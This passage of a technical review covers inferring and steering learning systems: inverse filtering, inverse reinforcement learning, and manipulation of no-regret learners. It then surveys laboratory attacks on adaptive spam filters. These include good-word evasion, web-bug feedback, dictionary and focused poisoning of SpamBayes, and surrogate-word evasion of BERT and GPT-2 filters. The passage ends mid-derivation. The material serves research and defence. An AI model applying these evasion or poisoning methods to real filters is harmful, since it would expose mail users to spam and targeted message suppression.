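$$f(U_1(s,x),\,x') \neq f(U_2(s,x),\,x')$$

The outsider cannot identify the rule if no sequence of messages they can send satisfies a condition like this. The "zorvex" test cannot distinguish the corrections-only filter from one that trains on both its mistakes and the messages it was unsure about, as SpamBayes recommends. To tell these two apart, the new word has to arrive in a message that the filter is unsure about and that the user then files as spam.

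Overnight retraining makes a negative result ambiguous. If the filter collects the day's mail and trains at 2 a.m., "zorvex" will still be at 0.5 at noon under either rule, and the outsider may wrongly conclude that the filter ignores correctly labeled mail. To avoid this, the outsider can plant several new words in the same message and test one after an hour, another the next morning and a third after a week. Each test uses a different word, so earlier tests do not affect later ones.

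Pooling many users' mail into one filter shrinks a single message's effect on the scores of familiar words, but not on those of unfamiliar ones. Suppose the filter has trained on a million spam and a million ham messages. If a familiar word occurs in 1,000 of each, one more spam message moves its score only from 0.5000 to 0.5002. The score for "zorvex" still jumps to 0.845, as it would in a small mailbox. An operator could remove this signal by ignoring any word found in fewer than, say, 100 messages.

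Pooling also lets the outsider plant the word in one account and check whether another reacts to it. If the second account reacts and nobody else has used the word, the accounts share state. If it doesn't react, the accounts may be separate, the retraining may not have run yet, or the operator may be discarding rare words.

### Inverse filtering: estimating what another system believes

Signal-processing researchers have fully worked out a related problem, in which the observed system updates its state by a formula the observer knows. Filtering means estimating something hidden from a series of noisy measurements, as a radar tracker does with an aircraft's position. In *inverse filtering*, someone on the aircraft's side, who knows where it has been and sees how the tracker's owner reacts, tries to infer the tracker's estimate of the aircraft's position.

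Mattila, Lourenço and colleagues (2019), in *What Did Your Adversary Believe?*, describe the situation in four lines:

$$x_k \sim P(x_{k-1},\cdot) \qquad \text{the aircraft moves}$$

$$y_k \sim B(x_k,\cdot) \qquad \text{the tracker gets a noisy reading}$$

$$\pi_k = T(\pi_{k-1},y_k) \qquad \text{the tracker updates its belief}$$

$$a_k \sim G(\pi_k,\cdot) \qquad \text{the tracker's owner acts}$$

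The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The first two lines form a *hidden Markov model*, in which the next position depends only on the present one and the tracker sees only noisy readings. The tracker's belief $\pi_k$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible position. The observer knows the positions $x_k$ and sees the actions $a_k$, but does not see the readings $y_k$ or the beliefs $\pi_k$. In this report's terms, $\pi_k$ is the tracker's state and $T$ is its update rule.

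When the aircraft can be in only a few zones, the update is

$$\pi_k = \frac{B_{y_k}P^{\top}\pi_{k-1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}B_{y_k}P^{\top}\pi_{k-1}}$$

The product $P^{\top}\pi_{k-1}$ gives the predicted probability that the aircraft will be in each zone after its next move. The diagonal matrix $B_{y_k}$ multiplies each zone's probability by the chance of getting reading $y_k$ there, and the denominator rescales the results to add up to 1.

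Mattila and colleagues simulated a system with three zones and three possible readings. For an aircraft in each zone, the table gives the probabilities of its next zone ($P$) and of the tracker's reading ($B$):

| Aircraft is in | Next: zone 1 | Next: zone 2 | Next: zone 3 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Zone 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
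| Zone 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The tracker's owner takes action 1 if the probability of zone 1 is at least 0.5, and action 2 otherwise. Suppose that the tracker starts with equal probabilities for the three zones. The prediction is then (0.30, 0.23, 0.47), and each reading leads to a different belief:

| Reading | New belief (zones 1, 2, 3) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56, 0.15, 0.29 | 1 |
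| 2 | 0.19, 0.40, 0.40 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.32, 0.06, 0.62 | 2 |

If the observer sees action 1, the reading must have been 1, and the observer knows the belief exactly. Action 2 leaves two possible beliefs, which the observer can weigh using the aircraft's true position. If the aircraft was in zone 2, reading 2 had probability 0.8 and reading 3 had probability 0.1, so the belief in the second row has probability 8/9, or about 0.89.

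Repeating this step gives the full recursion, which Mattila and colleagues took from earlier work. Let $q_k(\pi)$ be the probability, given everything the observer has seen up to step $k$, that the tracker's belief is $\pi$. Then

$$q_{k+1}(\pi)=\frac{1}{Z}\;G(\pi,a_{k+1})\sum_{\bar\pi}B\big(x_{k+1},\,y(\bar\pi,\pi)\big)\,q_k(\bar\pi)$$

where $y(\bar\pi,\pi)$ is the reading that would turn the old belief $\bar\pi$ into the new belief $\pi$. If there is no such reading, the term is zero. For each old candidate, the observer asks how likely the necessary reading was at the aircraft's true position. The observer adds these up, multiplies by the chance that belief $\pi$ would produce the action just seen, and divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

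Mattila and colleagues added a way for the observer to use later actions to improve earlier estimates. In one of their examples, the actions at steps 4 to 6 ruled out a belief that had still been possible at step 3. Computation limits both methods, because the number of candidates can triple with every reading, from 27 after three steps to about 3.5 billion after 20. Mattila and colleagues suggest tracking a random sample of the candidates instead.

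All this requires the observer to know in advance how the aircraft moves ($P$), how accurate the tracker's sensor is ($B$), how beliefs lead to actions ($G$) and what the tracker believed at the start ($\pi_0$). Mattila and colleagues argue that the observer controls the aircraft and can reason about what a rational adversary would do, but concede that knowing the sensor's accuracy is a stronger assumption.

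In a follow-up paper, *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems*, Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2020) proved that two trackers with different $P$ or $B$ cannot make the same updates from every belief, provided that all the probabilities in $P$ and $B$ are positive and the columns of each matrix are linearly independent. With three zones, the updates from four suitably spread beliefs for each reading are enough to identify the rule. In simulations, their algorithm often recovered both matrices from a sequence of about 50 beliefs without access to any readings, though it cannot determine which label the tracker gives to which reading.

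Those simulations gave the observer the beliefs directly. To infer beliefs from actions, the observer must know the cost function the adversary is trying to minimise, and the actions must provide enough information. In the theorem, an action is a set of freely chosen numbers, and three zones require at least two numbers. A verdict of "spam" or "ham" provides far less information than this.

The method works even if the tracker's estimates of $P$ and $B$ are poor, because the observer recovers the estimates that the tracker uses in its updates. The observer can then reconstruct the readings, compare them with the aircraft's true positions, and eventually estimate the sensor's accuracy better than the tracker does, unless the tracker recalibrates.

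Someone outside a mail filter is in a worse position than this observer. Spammers know the messages they sent, but the filter also learns from other people's mail and from corrections that spammers never see.

### Recovering a learner's goal from its progress

Unlike the tracker, many learning systems adjust their behaviour to increase a *reward*, such as clicks or points in a game. An outsider who works out the reward can predict what the system is learning to do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is already close to the best possible. Even then, more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good.

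Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, pointed out that a system that is still learning can reveal more than an expert, because it makes mistakes and corrects them. They assumed that the learner starts with a policy $p_1$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and improves it in one step to

$$p_2(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

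Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the old policy. The number $\alpha$ sets how much randomness the learner keeps. An observer who knows both policies can turn this around to get a reward:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\alpha\ln p_2(a\mid s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,p_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big]$$

The logarithm recovers the relative values of the actions. The other term corrects for the part of those values that comes from later steps. It uses the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much future rewards count, and the KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in the next situation $s'$. The recovered reward may differ from the true one by a "shaping" term, which does not change the best policy.

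When the learner has only one decision to make, the correction disappears. If it picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, it values that action more than the other by $\alpha\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about $\alpha$. If the observer thinks $\alpha$ is 0.7 when it is 0.3, the estimated difference will be more than twice the true one.

Jacq and colleagues deliberately made this error in a small grid world to see how much it mattered. The observer saw only 1,000 moves after each update, not the policies themselves. It always assumed the update formula above, although three of the four learners updated differently. The observer then trained its own policy on the reward it had inferred. The best possible score was 5.68.

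| Learner's method | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration (the assumed method) | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer scored higher than three of the learners and slightly lower than the fourth, by less than the variation between runs. A rough model of the update rule was therefore enough to find a useful reward on this tiny grid. With the exact policies and the correct $\alpha$, the observer reached 5.68 after only one update, while the learner itself had reached 0.72.

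Other versions of the problem also give the observer some of what it would otherwise have to infer. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the learner's behaviour and also the parameters of its policy after each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses behaviour alone but assumes that the observer knows the learning rate, which sets the size of the learner's steps.

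Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what an observer can infer when it knows less about the learner. One of their assumptions is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the whole period and what the learner earned. Watching such a learner can reveal its best action. In the simplest case, the observer can do about as well as the learner by guessing that the learner's latest action is best. But no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards, because a learner that has settled on the best action may not show whether the next best is slightly worse or far worse.

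Their other learner continues to choose worse actions some of the time, with a probability that depends on how much worse they are. Its estimates of the rewards improve at a guaranteed rate. An observer can recover the reward values from how often the learner chooses each action, up to a constant the observer must fix in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues left open whether the observer can also be guaranteed to match this learner's policy.

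### Steering a learner whose payoffs are known

An outsider who can predict how a system learns may also be able to choose what it learns. Game theorists study this with two players who play a game repeatedly: a *learner*, which follows a learning algorithm, and an *optimizer*, who takes that algorithm into account when planning moves. An optimizer can steer no-regret algorithms because they do not model their opponents. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) describes them as treating the other player's strategic moves as signals from the environment.

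The usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most that the optimizer can earn per round by committing to one strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, when the learner plays its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved under mild assumptions that an optimizer who knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. The optimizer slightly adjusts the Stackelberg strategy so that every response except the intended one lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount. A no-regret learner can therefore choose those other responses in only a vanishing share of the rounds.

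The optimizer can earn a higher payoff if it knows more about the learner's update rule. Many common algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of another action. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which the optimizer can exploit this. In the version below, each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
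|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer a payoff of −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no response gives the optimizer more than 0 on average.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner's totals become 50 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right, so the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing. Then the optimizer switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead after 50 rounds, and Mid's total takes all 500 remaining rounds to return to zero. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each, about 900 in all.

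The learner's total is about zero, and no single action would have earned it more over the whole game, so it has no regret even though the optimizer has made a large profit. The optimizer also did not need to probe the learner to find its state. A mean-based learner's state is essentially its running totals, and an optimizer who knows the payoffs can calculate these from its own moves.

Some learners give a stronger guarantee, called *no swap regret*, which means they would not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. The learner in the example fails this test because Mid would have earned it 1 in each of the 450 rounds when it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that against a learner with no swap regret, the optimizer cannot get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run.

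### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, removed the assumption that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. They asked whether the optimizer could discover them by playing and still reach the Stackelberg value. If all it knows is that the learner has no regret, the answer is no, even when there are only two possibilities to tell apart. Their proof uses two games, shown here with a small constant set to 0.1:

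| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

The optimizer's payoffs are the same in both games. In game 1, the learner always does better with Right, so the optimizer does best by playing Bottom, which earns 0.1 per round. In game 2, the learner does better with Left whenever the optimizer plays Top more than half the time. The optimizer can therefore earn almost 0.5 per round by playing Top slightly more than half the time, which leads the learner to play Left.

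An optimizer that does well in game 1 must play Bottom nearly all the time. A learner that replies with Right then has almost no regret in either game, so it can behave the same way in both. In game 2, this leaves the optimizer with 0.1 per round when it could have almost 0.5. The optimizer could experiment by playing Top more often, but the learner can ignore this until it would have reduced the optimizer's payoff too much in game 1, and only then start to respond normally. Zhang and colleagues proved that for every strategy of the optimizer, there is a no-regret learner that defeats it in this way. This is a worst case, since the learner is built around the optimizer's strategy, and few real systems would be.

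The no-regret guarantee is too weak to help because it limits only the learner's total regret over the whole game, not how it responds to any one move. Zhang and colleagues showed that two more specific classes of update rule are enough. An *ascent* learner shifts its probabilities after each round so that it would have done better against the optimizer's last move. If the optimizer plays Top 60% of the time, a learner that has been splitting its play evenly shifts towards Right in game 1 and towards Left in game 2. The optimizer can therefore tell the two games apart after one round, which it might never be able to do against an arbitrary no-regret learner.

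When the learner has two actions, the optimizer can generally use binary search to find the mixture at which the learner's shifts change direction, much as an outsider finds the boundary of a fixed classifier. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a similar search works with more than two.

The size of the shift is also informative for *mirror ascent*, a family of algorithms that move by a set step size. In one common version, the log-odds of Left against Right change by the step size times the difference between their payoffs. With a step size of 0.1, one round of Top moves the probability of Left from 0.5 to 0.525 in game 2, and to 0.4975 in game 1. An optimizer who knows the step size can divide the change in log-odds by it to get the payoff difference, and can average over repeated rounds if the shifts are noisy. The optimizer cannot detect a constant added to both of the learner's payoffs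 in a row, but doesn't need to, because it never affects the learner's choice. As long as the share of rounds spent exploring shrinks to zero, the optimizer's average payoff approaches the Stackelberg value.

In both methods, the optimizer sees the learner's probabilities in each round, which is close to score access. For a spam filter, the corresponding difference is between knowing that it performs well over a year and knowing how one more training message will change a word's score.

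### Results from 2026

Between these extremes, the optimizer may know that the learner uses one of a limited number of rules. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) considers a family of $K$ candidate rules, each with a memory of $m$ rounds. Identifying the right one takes up to the order of $mK$ rounds, so about 200 for 10 rules with a memory of 20. The optimizer can then compute the best sequence of moves for the remaining rounds. Limited memory makes probing much easier because the effects of a failed probe wear off after $m$ rounds, whereas they would remain in a spam filter that keeps its word counts indefinitely.

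In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a mediator who does not initially know the players' incentives alternates between rounds of learning about them and rounds of steering the players. The mediator can also pay the players. The average payment per round shrinks to zero, though the total may keep growing.

Finding the best plan can be hard even when the optimizer knows the update rule and the payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that for a broad range of mean-based learners, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence of moves, unless P = NP. The result applies to general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. The optimizer can still use simpler plans against the learner, such as playing close to the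 Stackelberg strategy. In zero-sum games, it can get close to the best result just by playing the best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round.

Adding noise to the learner's calculations does not reliably protect it either. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) give the example of a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that past kicks have made most rewarding to cover. A kicker who knows this rule can gain by alternating between sides to exploit the goalkeeper's adjustments, even if the goalkeeper's records are inaccurate and the kicker never sees the errors. For common learning rates that shrink over time, and under some conditions on the game and the noise, the kicker's extra gain grows with the square root of the number of kicks. After 10,000 kicks, it is on the order of 100 goals, or about one per hundred kicks.

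## Laboratory attacks on adaptive spam filters

In the early 2000s, free spam filters such as SpamBayes, POPFile and CRM114 let researchers test how much a private state protects a filter whose update rule is public.

### Are a user's innocent words a secret?

Graham (2002), a programmer whose earlier essay had inspired many of these filters, argued in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that training on each user's own mail made them hard to trick. Graham's own filter gives each word a spam probability, much as SpamBayes does, and combines the fifteen that are furthest from 0.5:

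$$P = \frac{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15}}{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

If eight of the fifteen words have a probability of 0.99 and seven have 0.01, all but one cancel out and the message scores 0.99. It scores 0.01 if the numbers are reversed. A spammer can therefore get a message past the filter by adding innocent words, but only words innocent enough to rank among the fifteen. Adding neutral words such as "onion" has no effect. The effective words appear unusually often in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends and terms from work. They differ for each recipient, and Graham wrote that spammers "have no way of figuring out what they are".

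A year later, in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that spammers had started padding messages with random dictionary words and passages from books or news articles. The filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. The passages had little effect because they resembled neither spam nor Graham's own mail.

This argument applies only to a filter trained on one person's mail. Graham also urged AOL and Microsoft to give their users initial filters trained on everyone's mail, because the people most likely to answer spam would not bother to train their own. In a shared filter, the innocent words are the same for all users, and a spammer can use an ordinary account to look for them.

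### Ten thousand messages to one user

Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tried to beat it and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. He later summarised them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*. In the first test, he added random words to a short spam message and got no feedback from the filter. The filter let through only 0.04% of the messages, as Paul Graham would have predicted.

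In the second test, each message also contained a *web bug*, a remote image whose address can identify the message. This lets the sender learn which messages the recipient opened. Graham-Cumming used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the user's filter.

The second filter is a surrogate model, trained on labels alone. It can pick out the useful words by comparing how often each word occurs in delivered messages and in the rest. Suppose four of the 10,000 messages were delivered, the same rate as in the first test. A word in two of those four and in 20 of the other 9,996 occurs in 50% of the delivered messages and 0.2% of the rest. If delivered messages take the place of ham, the SpamBayes formula gives this word a raw score of 0.004. Some words will score low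 only because they happened to be in a delivered message, but the attacker can test them again in new messages.

The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In a newsgroup thread, *spam classification breaker*, Peters (2004) guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The attack had recovered a few words with very low spam scores in one person's mailbox, which were a small part of a private state. It did not reveal the word counts or the scores of words Graham-Cumming had not tried, but a spammer doesn't need those.

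An image that loads is fairly good evidence of delivery, though it shows only that something opened the message. An image that doesn't load is ambiguous, because the filter may have blocked the message or the recipient may have ignored it. If the mail program never fetches remote images, the attacker can't tell delivered messages from blocked ones. The second filter then has no delivered messages to compare with the blocked ones, and the attacker must guess again. Atwood, a programmer, noted in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that Windows XP Service Pack 2 made Outlook Express block images from senders outside the user's address book.

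Another member of the newsgroup suggested that Graham-Cumming could have skipped the 10,000 messages and taken innocent words from his own web pages and public posts. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied that he had tried this with uncommon words found near his email address. Around 40% were "pure ham", but they worked less well than the words found with feedback. Peters had occasionally seen real spammers do something similar by replying to a person's mailing list post and quoting it in full. Such a reply almost certainly contains words that the person's filter considers innocent, but it costs much more than bulk mail and is more likely to annoy people than to sell them anything.

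Graham was therefore wrong that spammers had no way to discover the words, though he was right in practice about bulk spam, because sending thousands of test messages to each recipient is impractical. An attacker with one valuable target, like the one in Armiento's hoax, has more reason to make the effort.

### A disputed test of SpamBayes

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested whether a spammer could do without personal words. They trained SpamBayes and CRM114 on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages from public collections. To a short advertisement for spyware removal that both filters classified as spam, they then added words from either a dictionary or a list of common English words.

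CRM114 caught every version of the spam. Adding common words even tended to raise the spam score it assigned, perhaps because CRM114 also uses sequences of words and some of the random sequences resembled spam. SpamBayes did much worse, labeling 984 of 1,000 messages unsure with 50 common words added and 943 of them ham with 100. Dictionary words were about a quarter as effective.

The SpamBayes developers discussed these results in a thread called *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. Pitt (2004) pointed out that the test message had almost no headers, which SpamBayes uses as evidence and which any real message picks up on its way through mail servers. Pitt also suspected that 3,000 public ham messages contained many more common words than one user's mail would. Meyer (2004) added that the spam and ham came from different sources, that the filter had apparently trained on every message,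 and that Wittel and Wu had removed "spammy" words from their list.

Meyer repeated the test, first with public mail and then with his own. The table shows how many of 1,000 messages SpamBayes labeled ham or unsure when it trained on everything. It labeled the rest spam.

| Common words added | Wittel and Wu, public mail | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, own mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 ham, 984 unsure | 319 ham, 674 unsure | 0 ham, 343 unsure |
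| 100 | 943 ham, 57 unsure | 781 ham, 219 unsure | 0 ham, 495 unsure |
| 200 | 1,000 ham | 986 ham, 14 unsure | 0 ham, 613 unsure |
| 400 | 1,000 ham | 975 ham, 25 unsure | 0 ham, 827 unsure |

Meyer used the same message with the same missing headers in both runs, so the training mail can explain the difference between them but the headers can't. This is good evidence for Graham's argument, though it comes from one person's mailbox. An "unsure" rating is also only a partial failure for the spammer, because some mail programs leave such messages in the inbox.

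Meyer also varied the training rule. With 400 words added and his own mail as training data, SpamBayes labeled 173 of the 1,000 messages spam if it had trained on everything, but 918 if it had trained only on errors and unsure messages. With 50 words added and public mail as training data, training only on errors and unsure messages did worse, letting 892 messages pass as ham, compared with 319 when the filter trained on everything. An attacker who knew the program but not how the user trained it could not have predicted these results.

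### Good words, with and without queries

Lowd and Meek, whose theory of low-effort evasion appears above, also studied filters that many people share. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they again trained linear filters on mail from Hotmail users, this time a naive Bayes filter (the most common kind at the time) and a maximum entropy filter (a logistic model). They asked how many "good words" a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

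Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Choosing words that are common in public English text but rare in public spam worked better, and also needed no access to the filter. With the best choice of text, 112 words were enough for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the maximum entropy filter. However, the best text for one filter was the worst for the other. The 112 words for naive Bayes came from news articles, but the maximum entropy filter needed 735 words from the same source. A spammer who doesn't know the type of filter may therefore pick the wrong list.

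The attack was far more efficient when the attacker could see whether the filter blocked each test message. Lowd and Meek first found two messages that differed by a single word, one barely blocked and the other barely allowed through. They then added dictionary words to the blocked message one at a time, and any word that got it through was a good word. A longer version of the search also ranked the good words by strength.

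| Source of the word list | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter in ordinary use, but it was easier to fool once the attacker could send queries, because it gave some words very large weights. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries was a reasonable number to send to find a list of words that gets 10 million messages delivered. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 queries may be too many.

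Adding random errors to the filter's responses probably wouldn't protect it much, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. If the filter makes more errors near its spam threshold, the attacker can also use those errors to identify messages close to the threshold.

Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. They added good words to the spam in one set of 5,000 messages, retrained the filters on that set with the correct labels and extra weight, and tested them on another 5,000. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63 to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much of the disguised spam as they had of ordinary spam before the attacks.

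This partly answers the question at the end of Lowd and Meek's theoretical paper, whether an attack still works after the filter is retrained. The old word list did not, but the simulated spammer never searched the retrained filter for new words. That search might have taken only another few thousand queries. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that the defence depends on the operator retraining faster than spammers can find new words.

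### Poisoning: how little the attacker needs to know

Retraining also gives an attacker a way to change the filter. If spam contains many ordinary words, a filter that trains on it may learn to distrust those words in legitimate mail. In a 2004 experiment described by Graham-Cumming, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

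Nelson and colleagues turned this into a deliberate attack on SpamBayes. Their attacker could write any message body, but the filter always trained on the messages as spam. Because SpamBayes scores each word separately, an attacker who doesn't know which words matter to the victim can include them all. The attack doesn't require the private information that Graham was relying on.

The formula for word scores shows why a few such messages do so much damage. Take a mailbox with 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, the size Nelson and colleagues used in their main test, and add 101 spam messages that each contain the whole dictionary. For words that had previously appeared only in ham, the scores change as follows:

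| Ham messages containing the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

After the attack, the most common of the three words is still good evidence of ham, the second no longer counts as evidence either way, and the rarest has become evidence of spam. Many of a user's most personal words are rare, so they are especially easy to poison if the attacker's list includes them. In the experiments, a list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups did more damage than an English dictionary of 98,568 words because it included slang and common misspellings. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of ham.

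The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests because its messages were very long. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

A *focused attack* blocks a specific future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to include, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 target messages and an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. The attacker needed no information about the rest of the victim's mail.

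Graham-Cumming tried a third approach, which required knowing how the filter was trained but nothing about its state. He sent a naive Bayes filter large numbers of obvious spam messages whose bodies each contained only a random eight-letter word. The filter trained on every message, so each one increased its total count of spam. Words like "mortgage" then occurred in a smaller share of all spam, and their scores fell. The attack would not affect a filter that trained only on its mistakes.

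| Attack | What the attacker must know | Messages sent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary (Nelson and colleagues) | the victim's language; that the filter will train on the messages | 101, for 10,000 training messages | 36% of ham misclassified |
| Focused (Nelson and colleagues) | 30% of the words in the target message; that the filter will train on the messages | 300, for an inbox of 5,000 | verdict changed for 60% of targets |
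| One-word spam (Graham-Cumming) | that the filter trains on everything | 341,700 | spam caught fell from 99.8% to under 97% |

The focused attack's use of more specific knowledge also made it harder to stop. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures how each new message would affect the filter's accuracy on existing mail and rejects messages that would do too much harm. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary-attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack, whose damage may not show until the target message arrives.

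Spammers do not seem to have adopted these methods quickly. Mason (2008), who worked on the 2004 experiment with common words, wrote on the SpamBayes mailing list (*interesting paper*) that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks.

### What carries over to newer filters

These results are specific to the filters and mail collections tested. The researchers also tested the learned filter on its own, while many mail systems combine it with other checks. Nelson and colleagues noted that SpamAssassin uses its learned filter as only one component, so fooling it may not change the final verdict. Commercial filters present another difficulty because their rules are private. Still, recent tests show that replacing word counts with neural networks does not remove the basic weakness.

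Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six neural filters on public mail. They fed each word by itself to one filter, an LSTM (a network that reads words in order), and used the resulting spam scores to choose which words to alter in the test messages. Replacing the chosen words with a placeholder that the filters didn't recognise reduced the LSTM's accuracy on one collection from 98.6% to 55.4%. The same changes reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 98.9% to 88.8%, although the scores had come from the LSTM. The researchers altered legitimate mail as well as spam, so these figures don't measure the share of spam that would get through. The attack also required access to the filter's scores, which a spammer seldom has.

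Attacks can also search for a separate disguise for each message. One such attack in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cut a phishing detector's accuracy from 89% to 14%, using an average of about 122 queries per message. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of queries but could reuse one word list for millions of messages.

In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) designed their attack without querying the target filters. They trained a simple classifier as a surrogate, found the words that most easily changed its verdict from spam to legitimate, and added them to spam sent to filters based on BERT and GPT-2, two small, early language models. For mail from the energy company Enron, there were 11 such words, including "kaminski", "sitara" and "enrononline".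 Placed after the first sentence, they raised the share of spam that the fully trained filters missed from about 1% to 33% for GPT-2 and 35% for BERT. Placed at the end of the message, they raised it to only 5% and 3%, respectively. Placed at the very beginning, they worked every time, but the filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the added words may have pushed the spam past that limit.

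Many of these words are names from the recipients' working lives, the kind Graham had expected to stay secret. Tang and Li could find them because they trained the surrogate on mail from the same collection as the target's training data. An outsider without such mail would have to get the words some other way, as Graham-Cumming did with his web bugs. Neither Tang and Li nor Hotoğlu and colleagues retrained their filters on the altered messages, so their results do not show how long the attacks would work against a filter that learns.

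## Laboratory recovery of training methods and recent updates

When an operator keeps the update rule private, an outsider has to infer it from a finished model or from the differences between successive versions. Most experiments on this use models small enough for the researchers to train hundreds or thousands of them for comparison.

In many of the experiments, researchers try to recover *hyperparameters*, the settings an operator chooses before training begins. If the operator reuses these settings at the next retraining, they are part of the update rule.

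### A training setting from the finished weights

Many learning algorithms look for the weights that minimise the sum of the model's error on the training data and a penalty on large weights. Adding this penalty is called *regularisation*, and it makes the model less likely to fit noise in the data. The operator chooses the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. The larger $\lambda$ is, the less the weights respond to the data.

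Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how to calculate $\lambda$, the coefficient of the penalty, from the finished model. At the minimum, the gradients of the data loss and the scaled penalty cancel for each weight, so anyone who knows the data and the weights can solve for $\lambda$.

Take ridge regression with one weight, which predicts $y$ as $wx$ and minimises

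$$\tfrac12\sum_i (y_i - wx_i)^2 + \tfrac12\lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

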